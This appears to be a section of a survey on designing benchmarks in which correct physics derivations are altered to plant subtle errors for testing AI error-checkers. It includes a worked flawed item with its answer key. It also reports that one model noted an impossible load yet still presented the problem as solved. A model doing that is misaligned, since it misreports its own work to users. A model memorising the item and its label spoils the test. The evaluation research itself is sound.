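The term matters most for black holes. In imaginary time, a black hole's action equals its free energy F divided by its temperature. For a black hole in otherwise empty space, R is zero, so the bulk action vanishes, and *Modave Lecture Notes on de Sitter Space & Holography* (2023) points out that the entropy comes from the boundary term. In units where G, c, ħ and Boltzmann's constant are 1, a black hole of mass M has inverse temperature β = 8πM. On a distant sphere of radius r₀, the boundary term is −βr₀ + 3βM/2. Flat space with the same boundary gives −βr₀ + βM. Subtracting this leaves βM/2, so F = M/2. The entropy is then β(M − F) = 4πM², a quarter of the horizon's area, which is the established result. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, this is about 10⁷⁷ in units of Boltzmann's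 constant. Without the boundary term, the same calculation gives zero energy and zero entropy.

In the second case the surface term is part of the theory from the start. The equations of quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of the strong force, allow an extra term proportional to a constant θ. This term is a total derivative, so its integral is a pure surface term and it has no effect on the classical equations of motion. *Status of the strong CP problem* (Ai, 2026) explains that most physicists still keep it because QCD fields can wind around in topologically distinct ways, and the term gives each way a different quantum phase. Physicists widely expect a nonzero θ to slightly separate the positive and negative charge inside a neutron. Experiments find no such separation down to about 10⁻²⁶ electron charges times a centimetre, which limits θ (combined with a phase from the quark masses)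 to about 10⁻¹⁰. Why it should be so small is one of the main open questions in particle physics.

Aghaie and Sato (2026), in *A particle on a ring*, show the mechanism in a system simple enough for a test item. A particle with moment of inertia I moves on a ring at angle φ. Adding (θ/2π)φ̇ to its Lagrangian changes nothing classically, because this too is a total derivative. With ħ = 1, however, the quantum energy levels are

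E_n = (n + θ/2π)² / (2I), n = 0, ±1, ±2, …

A quantum particle on the ring has one lowest state, with zero energy, at θ = 0, and two, each with energy 1/(8I), at θ = π. The energies depend on θ because a path that winds around the ring k times picks up a phase of kθ, and paths with different k interfere. On an infinite line, no path can wind, and redefining the phase of the wave function removes θ. Dropping the term because it is a total derivative is therefore valid for a quantum particle on a line and for a classical particle on the ring, but not for a quantum particle on the ring.

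An item writer has good reason to prefer the ring to QCD, because an item about the ring can be labelled without settling whether θ has an observable effect in QCD. Ai and three co-authors have argued that it has none if one takes the volume of spacetime to infinity before summing over windings. Aghaie and Sato reply that this order fails to reproduce the exact energy levels on the ring, which seems a strong objection, and *Clearing up the Strong CP problem* (2025) also rejects the order. Ai's review, however, treats the question as open.

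The chiral anomaly, the third case, hides the surface term in a change of variable. For ordinary convergent integrals, replacing x by x + c makes no difference. In general,

∫ [f(x + c) − f(x)] dx = c [f(∞) − f(−∞)],

as long as f levels off at both ends. The left side looks like zero, but it is the integral of a total derivative, and a surface term is left over if f tends to different constants. The function x/√(1 + x²) tends to −1 and +1, so a shift by c changes the integral by 2c. Its near twin x/(1 + x²) tends to zero at both ends and allows the shift. Neither function has a convergent integral over positive x, so "the integral diverges" isn't what separates them. Numerically, with c = 1 and the integration cut off at ±10, the difference is 1.99 for the first function and 0.20 for the second. At ±1,000 it is 2.00 and 0.002.

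Quantum field theory has many divergent integrals over four-dimensional momentum. In a linearly divergent one, the integrand falls like 1/r³ at large momentum r, while the surface of a four-dimensional sphere grows like r³, so shifting the momentum leaves a finite remainder. In 1969 Stephen Adler, and separately John Bell and Roman Jackiw, studied a process in which such a shift matters. A derivation that shifts variables freely appears to prove that massless particles conserve both electric charge and axial charge, which is the number of right-handed particles minus the number of left-handed ones. With the remainder included, no choice of variables preserves both laws, and keeping electric charge conserved forces axial charge to change at a definite rate.

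Ai describes the consequences for QCD. If axial charge were conserved for massless quarks, the theory would predict nine unusually light particles. Experiments find eight, and the ninth candidate, the η′, is much heavier. The rate of change of the axial charge contains the same combination of fields as the θ term, so discarding that combination as a total derivative restores the wrong prediction.

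Most modern calculations avoid the problem with dimensional regularization, a method that makes shifts legal by working in slightly fewer than four dimensions. The difficulty then moves to defining left- and right-handed in such a space. A checker that flags every shift in a divergent integral would raise false alarms throughout the literature. (Finite leftovers of divergent integrals were also behind the dispute over the Higgs boson's decay into two photons, which a later section takes up.)

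### Other standard moves

In many standard moves, as in dropping a surface term, a short phrase stands in for a condition that the case at hand must meet. Five of these moves are common enough that a test set should include them.

A perturbation expansion writes the answer as a series in a small quantity and keeps the first few terms. Lu and colleagues write the condition for energy levels as |λ⟨m|V|n⟩| ≪ |E_m − E_n|, where the left side measures how strongly the disturbance λV connects levels m and n. *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) uses an example with an exact solution, in which two electrons hop between two sites with strength t and sharing a site adds an energy U. The energy gap between the lowest state and the states with parallel spins is (√(U² + 16t²) − U)/2, which expands to 4t²/U − 16t⁴/U³ + …. This series converges only below t/U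 = 0.25. At t/U = 0.1, the second term reduces the error from 3.9% to 0.3%. At t/U = 0.4, it slightly increases the error, from 44% to 48%, and above 0.5 the two-term formula gives a negative gap while the true one stays positive. Whether including the next order improves the estimate therefore depends on t/U.

Whether an approximation is accurate enough also depends on what it is used to calculate. Nee and colleagues find that 4t²/U is within 5% of the true gap up to t/U = 0.1146. The formula also implies that the gap grows as t², but this exponent is within 0.05 of the true one only up to t/U = 0.0822. By these tolerances, a derivation at t/U = 0.1 can use the formula for the gap but not for the exponent.

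Their second example uses a formula outside its regime. A light object on a spring in thick syrup obeys εx″ + x′ + x = 0 in suitable units, where ε measures its inertia. For small ε it is standard to drop the first term, which gives x = e^(−τ) at time τ. If the object starts from rest at x = 1, this stays within 0.05 of the true position for ε up to 0.065. But the simplified solution has an initial velocity of −1 instead of 0, however small ε is. Neglecting inertia is therefore valid for calculating the position, or the velocity after a short delay.

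The saddle-point method approximates an integral by the contribution from around the point where the integrand is largest. This works if one narrow peak outweighs everything else, but a derivation can find one peak and miss a higher one. *Introduction to black hole thermodynamics* has an example in anti-de Sitter space, a spacetime whose negative cosmological constant confines matter like a box of size ℓ. At temperatures above 0.276/ℓ, a large black hole solves the equations, but so does hot empty space, whose action is 0. The solution with the lower action dominates, and that is the black hole only above 1/(πℓ), about 0.318/ℓ. At 0.35/ℓ the black hole's action is −0.34ℓ², so evaluating the integral at the black hole solution is right. At 0.30/ℓ its action is +0.17ℓ², so the same step uses the wrong solution.

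Rotating the integration contour turns an oscillating integral along the real axis into a well-behaved one along the imaginary axis. The rotation must not cross a pole, a point where the integrand is infinite, and the integrand must fall off fast enough far from the origin. For a particle of energy E, the integral of 1/(ω² − E² + iε) over all frequencies ω is −iπ/E as the positive quantity ε goes to 0. Its poles lie just below +E and just above −E, so a counterclockwise rotation crosses neither. In problems about how a system responds to a past disturbance, the integrand is 1/((ω + iε)² − E²) instead. Both poles are then below the real axis, the rotation crosses the one near −E, and the true integral is 0. Someone who rotates anyway still gets −iπ/E. The two derivations differ only in the placement of iε, which many papers omit.

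Mean-field factorization replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. It is reliable when every particle interacts weakly with very many others, because their fluctuations nearly cancel. For the Ising model of the previous section, with coupling J between neighbouring spins, it predicts that a one-dimensional chain becomes magnetic below the temperature 2J/k. The predicted magnetization at half that temperature is 0.96, but the exact magnetization of an infinite chain is 0 at every temperature above absolute zero. If each spin interacts equally with all the others, with a strength inversely proportional to their number, the factorization becomes exact as the system grows.

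| Move | Validity condition | A way to break it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation expansion | The disturbance connects levels much more weakly than their spacing | Raise t/U from 0.1 to 0.4 in the two-site model | Solve a small case exactly and compare successive orders |
| Saddle point | One narrow peak outweighs all others | Cool the anti-de Sitter black hole from 0.35/ℓ to 0.30/ℓ | Find the other stationary points and compare their actions |
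| Rotating the integration contour | No pole in the swept region, and fast enough decay far away | Move the pole near −E from above the real axis to below it | Integrate along the real axis with several small values of ε |
| Mean-field factorization | Correlations between fluctuations are small | Replace all-to-all coupling by a chain | Compare with exact averages for several system sizes |
| Formula used outside its regime | The neglected term is small for the quantity and time in question | Ask for the syrup-damped object's initial velocity instead of its position | Solve the full equation numerically |

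## Building a test item from a correct derivation

The matched pairs in the last two sections are mostly single steps. A test item also needs a problem, a derivation in numbered steps that leads to a result, and a hidden label that gives the first wrong step or records that there is none. The procedure below is a design that nobody seems to have carried out in full for theoretical physics, though most of its steps have precedents in tests built from mathematics solutions, research papers or engineering problems.

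### The procedure

1. Choose a correct derivation whose result has a certificate, preferably from a method that the derivation doesn't use.
2. Find a step that uses a standard move and write down its validity condition for this case.
3. Change the problem or the step so that the condition fails, and leave the wording of the move alone.
4. Recalculate every later line from the wrong one, so that the derivation stays consistent with itself.
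5. Calculate the right result for the changed problem independently, and confirm that the derivation no longer reaches it.
6. Write the valid twin, which makes the same move in the same words where the condition holds. Often the original derivation will do.
7. Look for anything besides the physics that separates flawed items from valid ones, such as length, number of steps or unusual hedging, and remove it.
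8. Keep part of the set secret.

In step 3, it is usually better to change the problem, because the sentence the checker has to judge can then stay exactly the same.

### One item from start to finish

The derivation can start from the last particle-in-a-box state discussed in the previous section, for which dropping the surface terms gives the right answer. With u = 2x/a, the walls are at u = ±1 and the state is ψ = A(1 − 2u² + u⁴), where A makes the total probability 1. Energies below are in units of ħ²/(ma²) and times in units of ma²/ħ, so the energy operator H is −2 d²/du². The goal is to derive how quickly the particle leaves this state. At first, the probability of still finding it there falls as 1 − (t/τ)², where τ = 1/ΔE and ΔE is the energy spread.

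1. The state ψ = A(1 − 2u² + u⁴) vanishes at both walls.
2. Its average energy is ⟨H⟩ = −2∫ψψ″ du = 6.
3. The average squared energy is ⟨H²⟩ = 4∫ψ″ψ″ du.
4. We integrate by parts twice. The surface terms vanish at the walls, so ⟨H²⟩ = 4∫ψψ⁽⁴⁾ du.
5. Since ψ⁽⁴⁾ = 24A, this gives ⟨H²⟩ = 126.
6. The energy spread is ΔE = √(126 − 6²) = 9.49.
7. Hence τ = 1/ΔE = 0.105.

Line 4 contains the standard move. As the previous section showed, the surface term that can cause an error contains the product ψ′ψ″. Here that term vanishes because ψ′ is zero at the walls.

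The item writer breaks the condition by changing two coefficients, so that the state becomes ψ = A(1 − 3u² + 2u⁴). This state still vanishes at the walls, so line 1 remains true. But at u = 1 its slope is now 2A and its second derivative is 18A, and the surface term is 72A². The writer leaves the wording of line 4 unchanged and recalculates the rest.

| | Valid twin | Flawed item | Correct values for the flawed item |
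|---|---|---|---|
| State, up to the factor A | 1 − 2u² + u⁴ | 1 − 3u² + 2u⁴ | 1 − 3u² + 2u⁴ |
| ⟨H⟩ | 6.00 | 11.77 | 11.77 |
| ⟨H²⟩ | 126.0 | 232.6 | 668.8 |
| ΔE | 9.49 | 9.70 | 23.03 |
| τ | 0.105 | 0.103 | 0.043 |

Lines 5 to 7 follow correctly from line 4, so the label is "first wrong step: 4". For the certificate, the integral in line 3 gives 668.8 directly. A sum over energy levels, like the one in the previous section, is a second check. The two lowest levels that contribute add 20.8 and 273.7, and every other term is positive, so ⟨H²⟩ is above 294 and can't be 232.6.

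The more famous parabola from the previous section would make a worse item. Its flawed derivation ends in a negative variance, so a checker could reject it from the last line without checking the surface terms. The flawed result here is a plausible number, close to the twin's.

In the previous section, the derivation dropped the surface terms "because ψ vanishes at the walls". In the valid twin, that reason would be inadequate even though the step is right, so a checker could rightly object to it. Line 4 is therefore just the statement that the surface terms vanish, which is true in the valid twin and false in the other item.

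One pair like this isn't enough. If every valid twin had zero slope at the walls, a checker could pass by accepting any state with zero slope there. The state proportional to 5 − 6u² + u⁴ can serve as a second valid twin. Its slope at the walls is not zero, but its second derivative is, so line 4 is correct for it too.

### Making sure that the error is an error

The example follows Abram's advice to plant errors that are algebraically consistent but physically wrong. Abram's other example is a wrong dispersion relation, the formula that relates a wave's frequency to its wavelength. Every line after it can be algebraically correct and still describe the wrong kind of wave.

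Abram also warns that if a separate program or model generates subtle errors, someone has to verify that each one is really an error and not an acceptable variation. This difficulty arose in an engineering test, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), which gave 12 models problems about steel beams and spinning disks. In the flawed problems, the load was above the beam's collapse load or the disk was spinning faster than its burst speed. Two independent solvers computed every limit, but the text didn't say which of two beam sections sets the strength where they meet at a support. Standard theory uses the weaker one, but a reader who used the stronger one would find 14 of the 20 overloaded beams in the main set solvable. The ambiguity didn't explain most of the models' mistakes, but showing this required a control in which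 the problem stated the rule. Anthropic's Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of the 20 in that control.

Rounding caused a similar problem. The smallest violations put the load only 0.01% above the limit, and a reader who assumes the printed dimensions are rounded could consider such a beam safe. Yang and Wang found that beams overloaded by 10% or more stayed over the limit at every rounding extreme they tried, whereas those overloaded by 3% or less did not. The numbers in a physics item should therefore either be marked as exact or be kept well away from the edge of the validity condition.

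Even careful pipelines let some non-errors through. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, two of them in physics. Their pipeline discarded edits such as changing a parameter to another permissible value. When they audited 40 of the surviving errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, 2 not errors and 5 ambiguous. Physics has an advantage here because many of its claims allow a calculated certificate, which avoids most of this problem.

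The source derivation can also contain a mistake. Abram lists four possible outcomes: the checker finds the planted error, finds one that was already in the source, flags a correct step, or misses the planted error. Automatic scoring can reliably identify only the first and the last, and it will count the second as a false alarm. This is the main reason to start from a derivation with a certified result, though such a derivation could still contain two errors that cancel.

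### Writing errors by hand or by program

Experts can write the errors or mark those in existing solutions. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions, including mathematics and science, in which experts either confirmed each solution or marked its specific errors. Expert work is slow, and handmade errors can still be easy to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers with help from a language model. The first version's errors were so basic that the test was saturated immediately. Litvak made it harder mainly by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a key measure was calculated. The best model then caught 71 errors, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions.

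This technique can't be used for a physics test set, because deleting the reason for a correct step only leaves a justification gap, and a checker that doesn't flag the gap has not made an error. The difficulty therefore has to come from the validity condition.

A program can generate many items from one template, each at a chosen distance from the point where the condition fails. Yang and Wang did this with overloads from 0.01% to 30%. In one part of the test, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 accepted all six beams that were 0.03% over the limit and rejected all six that were 0.1% over. Abram recommends varying difficulty this way in general, because a curve of performance against difficulty is more informative than a single score.

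The size of the error in the box example can also be adjusted, by changing s in states of the form 1 − (1 + s)u² + su⁴. These states all vanish at the walls, but the surface terms vanish only for s = 1 and s = 1/5. The flawed derivation underestimates ⟨H²⟩ by 65% at s = 2, 12% at s = 1.1 and 1.2% at s = 1.01. A checker that evaluates the surface term should do equally well on all three, but one that relies on a rough numerical estimate will start to fail as s approaches 1. Because only two values of s are valid, a large set built from this template alone would soon reveal which values to accept, so the twins need other states as well.

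### Errors written by language models

The two most relevant precedents use language models to write the errors, which is the cheapest way to get thousands of them. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain errors of a given class. The solutions came from PRM800K, a collection of mathematics solutions whose steps were labeled by human annotators. *PRMBench* has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Its solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

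Three of the nine classes in PRMBench come close to disguised errors. "Domain consistency" covers steps that use a statement that is valid in other cases but not this one. "Deception resistance" covers statements that look right but contain a subtle alteration, and "prerequisite sensitivity" covers missing conditions. Two other classes cover redundant and circular reasoning. A redundant step may be true, so a physics test set that labelled it wrong would penalize checkers for accepting sound work.

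Song and colleagues tested 25 models and also had people do the task. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and combines performance on right and wrong steps. People scored 83.8 overall and the best models 68.8.

| Class in PRMBench | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Domain consistency | 81.3 | 73.8 |
| Deception resistance | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | 81.6 | 63.3 |

Of the three, the models did worst on missing conditions, which fits the worry about validity conditions. However, the best scores in the first and last rows come from a subset of 394 problems. In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later reached 67.7 overall with a small process reward model that classifies the error before it scores the step. All of these models are more than a year old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

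The second precedent, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), started from 623 whole machine-learning papers that a major conference accepted in 2025. A language model listed each paper's main claims and then, for each claim, rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held. Editing several passages for a single error keeps the paper coherent, just as recalculating the later lines does for a derivation.

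A fresh copy of the model first removed errors that were invalid or looked too easy. It then tried to find each remaining error in the altered paper, and Xi and colleagues discarded the ones it found. GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors, of which 468 survived all the filters and the final conversion to PDF. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025, of which 1,287 survived. Keeping at most one error per paper from each model left 713 paper-error pairs.

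Xi and colleagues then told five models to look for errors and return up to ten suspicious passages in order of importance. GPT-5 did best. One of its passages contained the error in 39.1% of cases, but its first choice did in only 9.0%. Nobody seems to have published newer scores on FLAWS, though later models have scored much higher on similar tests. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the errors planted by Nguyen and colleagues when used in a review system that reads a paper passage by passage. But those errors hadn't been filtered to remove the ones a strong model can find, so this result isn't comparable with GPT-5's.

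Nguyen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5, with the same system, caught 83.3% of false claims but only 47.3% of small mathematical edits such as changed signs and indices. Sign flips are evidently not always easy to spot in a long paper, so the argument against using them has to rest on what they measure.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the models that write and filter the errors may share blind spots with the models under test. If so, the set would contain mostly mistakes that language models notice, and the scores would be too high.

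Filtering for difficulty can also concentrate bad labels. Suppose 1,000 items are labelled as flawed, but 50 of them are sound. A filter that removes every item the models solve might take out 80% of the genuine errors and leave 190. Most of the 50 mislabelled items would stay, because a model that correctly judges them sound appears to have failed. About a fifth of the final set would then be mislabelled. This doesn't seem to have happened in FLAWS, where human annotators judged 90% of Gemini's errors and 97% of GPT-5's valid in samples of 59 each. Still, it is safer to obtain the certificate before filtering. In PRMBench, five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and found more than 92% of the alterations correct, so almost 500 items in the whole set could be faulty.

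For disguised errors, it seems best for a physicist to choose the move and write down its condition, for a program to vary the numbers and calculate the certificates, and for a language model to do no more than rephrase the text. The model should rephrase both members of a pair with the same instructions, so that its style doesn't distinguish them.

### How many errors, and where they lead

FLAWS has one error per paper, PRMBench about two per solution and Litvak's set ten per paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) chose an error density between these extremes. They wrote about 12 errors for each of 30 papers in astrophysics and machine learning, and spread them over three copies of the paper because they thought a low density was more realistic. They left a fourth copy clean to count false alarms.

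In a derivation of ten or twenty lines, one error is better than several. The label then marks a single line, and every later line is either correct or a consequence of the error. If there is a second error, a checker that misses the first but finds the second has done something useful, yet it fails a test scored on finding the first wrong step.

The planted error should usually change the final result, since a wrong result is the easiest thing to certify. But if every error did so, a checker could pass the test by working out the answer another way, without reading the steps. The set should therefore include some items whose conclusion is true despite the error. For example, suppose the box derivation ended with the statement that the energy spread exceeds 4.93, the lowest energy in the box. Line 4 would still be wrong, but the conclusion would be true because the flawed value of 9.70 and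 the correct value of 23.03 both exceed 4.93. The certificate for such an item has to cover the faulty line, not just the result.

### Why the items come in pairs

Matched pairs prevent a checker from scoring well just by being strict or lenient. If the checker gets credit only when it both rejects the flawed item and accepts its correct twin, accepting everything or rejecting everything scores zero. Tossing a coin for each item scores 25% on average.

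*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) contains 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments. In each pair, one proposal is based on a published experiment and the other is a copy with one methodological flaw. A model planned the flaw and then edited the text to fit. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of it. Further checks made sure that the two versions described different experiments and that a reader could detect the flaw without the original paper. About 8% of the flaws break the conditions of a theorem, bound or other formal guarantee on which the experiment relies, which makes them similar to disguised errors. Human validators judged an estimated 86% of the pairs valid.

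The models saw both versions and had to pick the sounder one. They got credit for a pair only if they chose correctly whichever version came first. The best two did so on 78–79% of the pairs. Opus 4.6 was right 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but got only 43% of the pairs right in both orders. When models chose the flawed version, they sometimes praised it for following common practice, which is the mistake a disguised error should provoke.

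A test of derivation checkers should present the correct derivation and its altered copy in different sessions, in random order, and combine the verdicts afterwards. Showing both together draws attention to the line that differs, and the checker no longer has to decide whether there is an error at all. A physicist with a new derivation has to make that decision without a second version for comparison.

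Yang and Wang use the word "twins" more loosely. Their valid and flawed problems come from the same generator but have different dimensions and loads. This is enough to compare error rates, but a difference in results between two particular problems could have many causes.

### Removing cues

Pairs don't help if something other than the physics reveals which member is flawed. Yang and Wang checked for this by measuring how well the stated load or speed alone separated flawed problems from valid ones. They used the probability that a randomly chosen flawed problem has the larger value, so 0.5 means the value is useless as a clue. In an earlier set of theirs, this probability was between 0.94 and 1.00, so a model could have passed by rejecting problems with large values. In the new set, it was between 0.48 and 0.57. They also trained simple classifiers on all the stated inputs and found no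 consistent clue, although they note that their sample was too small to rule out a weak one.

The same check works for derivations. One trains a simple classifier to predict the labels from the word count, the number of steps, the size of the final answer and the frequency of phrases such as "clearly" or "it is easy to see". If it beats chance on pairs it hasn't seen, these features reveal something about the labels. The box pair passes on most counts, since both members have seven lines and the same sentences, but the twin's values of 6 and 126 are whole numbers and the flawed item's are not. A real set should include some flawed items with whole-number values and some valid items without them.

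Explanations can also reveal a planted error, though more subtly. Someone who plants an error tends to defend it, and a sentence defending the validity of one step is suspicious when no other step is defended. The flawed derivation and its correct twin must therefore either both include that defense or both omit it.

### What to ask the checker

Abram distinguishes a request to find an error from a request for a review. Later experiments show how much the request can matter. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, the detailed instructions raised the share of errors found from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 found about 61% with either prompt.

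Yang and Wang found an even larger effect. When Opus 5 had to return a full set of results, it rejected only 1 of 20 overloaded beams. In some replies it noted that the load was too high but still reported the problem as solved. When it was asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected every impossible beam and disk in a new set, with no false alarms.

The prompt's wording can also make a model too strict. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), a test on research proposals, GPT-5.4 rejected nearly all of the sound proposals when given an aggressive prompt.

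The main condition should be a neutral request for a review, because that is how people will use a checker. It also helps to run the flawed items a second time and tell the checker that they contain an error. If the checker then finds the error in line 4, it was able to see the problem the first time but didn't raise it. If it still misses the error, it probably lacks the physics knowledge to find it. The second prompt would be false for the valid twins, so any objection it provoked would be weak evidence about the checker.

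### Keeping part of the set secret

Once a test set is public, later models may have trained on it. Litvak published everything and accepted that this would end the test's usefulness, reasoning that anyone can plant errors in ten new papers. Zubeldia and colleagues used papers that appeared after all their models' training cutoffs. This protection lasts only until the next generation of models.

It is harder to build a physics set from problems the checker hasn't seen, because many of the best examples are textbook paradoxes with published solutions. Changing the state, the potential or the notation helps, since the checker then can't simply recall the answer. For systems that can search the web, Abram suggests restricting access during the test or masking identifying details.

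A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure, the programs that calculate the certificates and a sample of the items, and to keep the remaining items on a server that returns only scores. Both members of a pair have to be published or withheld together, because anyone who has seen one member and its label can guess the other's label without doing any physics.

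## Who decides that a step is wrong, and what it costs

Every item built this way needs a hidden label, and the obvious person to assign it is a physicist who knows the field. Physicists disagree about such labels more often than one might expect, partly because calling a step wrong can refer to a fault in the physics or in the explanation.

### Three labels

Line 4 of the box derivation in the previous section states that the surface terms vanish at the walls. This is true in the valid twin because the slope of the wave function is zero at the walls, but the derivation omits that reason.

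If annotators can only mark a step right or wrong, one who asks whether the equation holds will mark line 4 right, while one who grades it like an exam proof will mark it wrong. The stricter grading has a precedent in *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test of checkers on competition mathematics, which gave no credit for "X follows from Y" if the solution hadn't sufficiently justified Y.

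Either label for line 4 spoils the test. If the label is "right", a checker that replies "you have not shown that the slope vanishes" is marked as raising a false alarm, even though its request is fair. If the label is "wrong", line 4 counts as wrong in both members of the pair, so the pair no longer tests whether a checker can tell a true step from a false one.

Three labels avoid this:

- **Valid:** the step is true, and its reason is in the text or follows at once from earlier lines.
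- **Justification gap:** the step is true, but the reader has to find the reason.
- **False:** what the step asserts does not hold in this derivation.

A calculation can usually show whether a step is false. The line between "valid" and "gap" depends on the reader, but annotators can disagree about it without putting the more important label, "false", in doubt. A true step with an inadequate reason, such as "the surface terms vanish because ψ does", is awkward to label, and it seems simplest to call it a gap and keep such lines out of the test set.

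In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) use three labels for mathematics, but apply them to objections instead of steps. An objection is "not real", "minor" or "substantial", and only a substantial one is a reason to reject the solution. They wrote a separate severity policy for each of their three benchmarks, so the same missing lemma can be a reason to reject an olympiad solution but not a research proof. For the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify, a missing nontrivial argument is substantial even if the final answer is right. For problems from the Putnam, a university competition, a gap can be minor if a competent reader can readily fill it. For research-level proofs, a gap is minor if the solution states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, even if a reader could not readily fill in the details.

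Published physics is closest to the research policy. Line 4 would probably count as minor under all three policies, since checking the slope takes a few seconds, but the verdicts could easily differ for an unproved claim that a boundary term vanishes in an interacting field theory.

"Minor" in this scheme also covers a false statement that the solution never uses. A physics test set should label such a statement false and record separately whether anything depends on it, because a certificate can show whether the statement is true but not whether it matters to the solution.

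### How often experts disagree

In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues, a group based mainly at Yale, published *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, an audit of how six physics benchmarks grade final answers. They wanted to know why strong models scored so poorly on these benchmarks. Three of the six, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, consist largely of exercises and exam-style problems. The group gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 questions from each of these three, with up to five attempts per question on PHYBench and one on the others. Physicists then reviewed the 152 questions on which the original grader had rejected every attempt.

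Only 4 of the 152 cases were the model's errors. In 91 cases the grader rejected a correct answer. For example, it gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had √6P/18, which is the same number. In the other 57 cases the question or its reference answer was defective.

One of those defects is close to a disguised error. The question was whether a particle on a damped spring can ever return to equilibrium sooner with less than critical damping. The key's answer was no, presumably because critical damping is known to be fastest, but that rule holds only if the particle isn't allowed to overshoot. A critically damped particle released from rest never quite reaches equilibrium, while one with less damping passes through it after a finite time.

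The figure of 148 out of 152 needs to be read with care, because nobody audited the answers that the grader accepted. Some of those could match a faulty key or reach the right number through a wrong derivation. The share also depends on the model, since a weaker one would have made more real mistakes, and faults in the benchmark would have caused a smaller part of its rejections. In the benchmarks themselves, at least 57 of the 300 questions, or 19%, were defective.

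The audit also measured how often physicists agree. It covered 250 questions, including 98 rejected ones from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. Two PhD students independently reviewed 196 of the 250 and classified each as a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error. They agreed on 140, or 71%, but every reviewer could see the same AI-written preliminary review, which may have raised the agreement. A third review settled the disagreements.

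Most of the disagreements were about whether to blame the question or the grader, which matters less here. But in 22 cases, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. That is more than the total number of model errors in the final tally, which was 12 across all 250 questions.

More senior experts make mistakes too. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research-level problems with their own solutions. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed from several of the reference answers, and the organisers at first counted these as the model's errors. The experts then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and after they corrected them, the model's answers were right in each of these cases. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50. Chandra and colleagues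 don't say how many solutions were corrected, so the experts' error rate can't be calculated.

Disagreement with a strong model is evidently a good reason to recheck a label, but it should not be the only one. If a source derivation contains an error that both its author and the model overlook, they agree that it is valid and nobody rechecks it. Disguised errors are especially likely to be missed this way. A random sample of the test set's undisputed labels therefore needs rechecking too.

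Repeated human review doesn't remove all errors either. After three rounds of review, 42 of the 200 solutions in Hard2Verify were annotated as entirely correct. Nie and colleagues re-examined the set and changed 5 of the 42 to invalid, and a human expert confirmed the changes. One of the five cites a theorem that doesn't exist. Another assumes that if a rectangle is cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, every cut must run all the way across. The reviewers missed a simple counterexample, a square cut into a top half and two bottom quarters, where the vertical cut stops at the middle of the top piece's lower edge.

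### The dispute over Higgs decay to two photons

In these cases the experts accepted the correction once they saw it, but in 2011 experienced particle theorists looked at the same integral and continued to disagree about its value.

Raymond Gastmans, Sau Lan Wu and Tai Tsun Wu had recalculated how often a Higgs boson decays into two photons. The Higgs doesn't interact with photons directly, so the decay goes through a loop of other particles, mainly W bosons. Since the 1970s, physicists had written the contribution of the W loop as

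F = 2 + 3τ + 3τ(2 − τ) arcsin²(1/√τ),

where τ is 4 times the squared ratio of the W mass to the Higgs mass, and τ is at least 1. Gastmans, Wu and Wu obtained the same formula without the 2.

The difference comes from an integral over the momentum l in the loop, whose integrand is

(l² g_μν − 4 l_μ l_ν)/(l² − B)³.

Here g_μν is the spacetime metric and B doesn't depend on l. In four dimensions, averaging over all directions replaces l_μ l_ν with l² g_μν/4. The numerator then cancels and the integral comes out as zero. This averaging is a standard move, but it is valid only when the integral converges, and here each of the two terms diverges.

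Dimensional regularization works in n dimensions, where averaging gives l² g_μν/n instead, so the numerator keeps a factor of 1 − 4/n. That factor goes to zero as n approaches 4, but it multiplies an integral that grows like 1/(4 − n). The product tends to −iπ²/2 times g_μν, and this finite remainder produces the 2.

Gastmans, Wu and Wu thought the remainder was an artefact of changing the number of dimensions. They also argued on physical grounds that the loop should contribute nothing as the W's mass goes to zero, because the Higgs couples to the W in proportion to that mass. Their formula goes to zero in this limit, while the old one tends to 2.

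Mikhail Shifman, Arkady Vainshtein, Mikhail Voloshin and Valentin Zakharov replied within weeks that this argument fails. A massive W can oscillate along its direction of motion. As the W's mass goes to zero, this oscillation behaves like a separate charged particle that still couples to the Higgs and contributes the 2.

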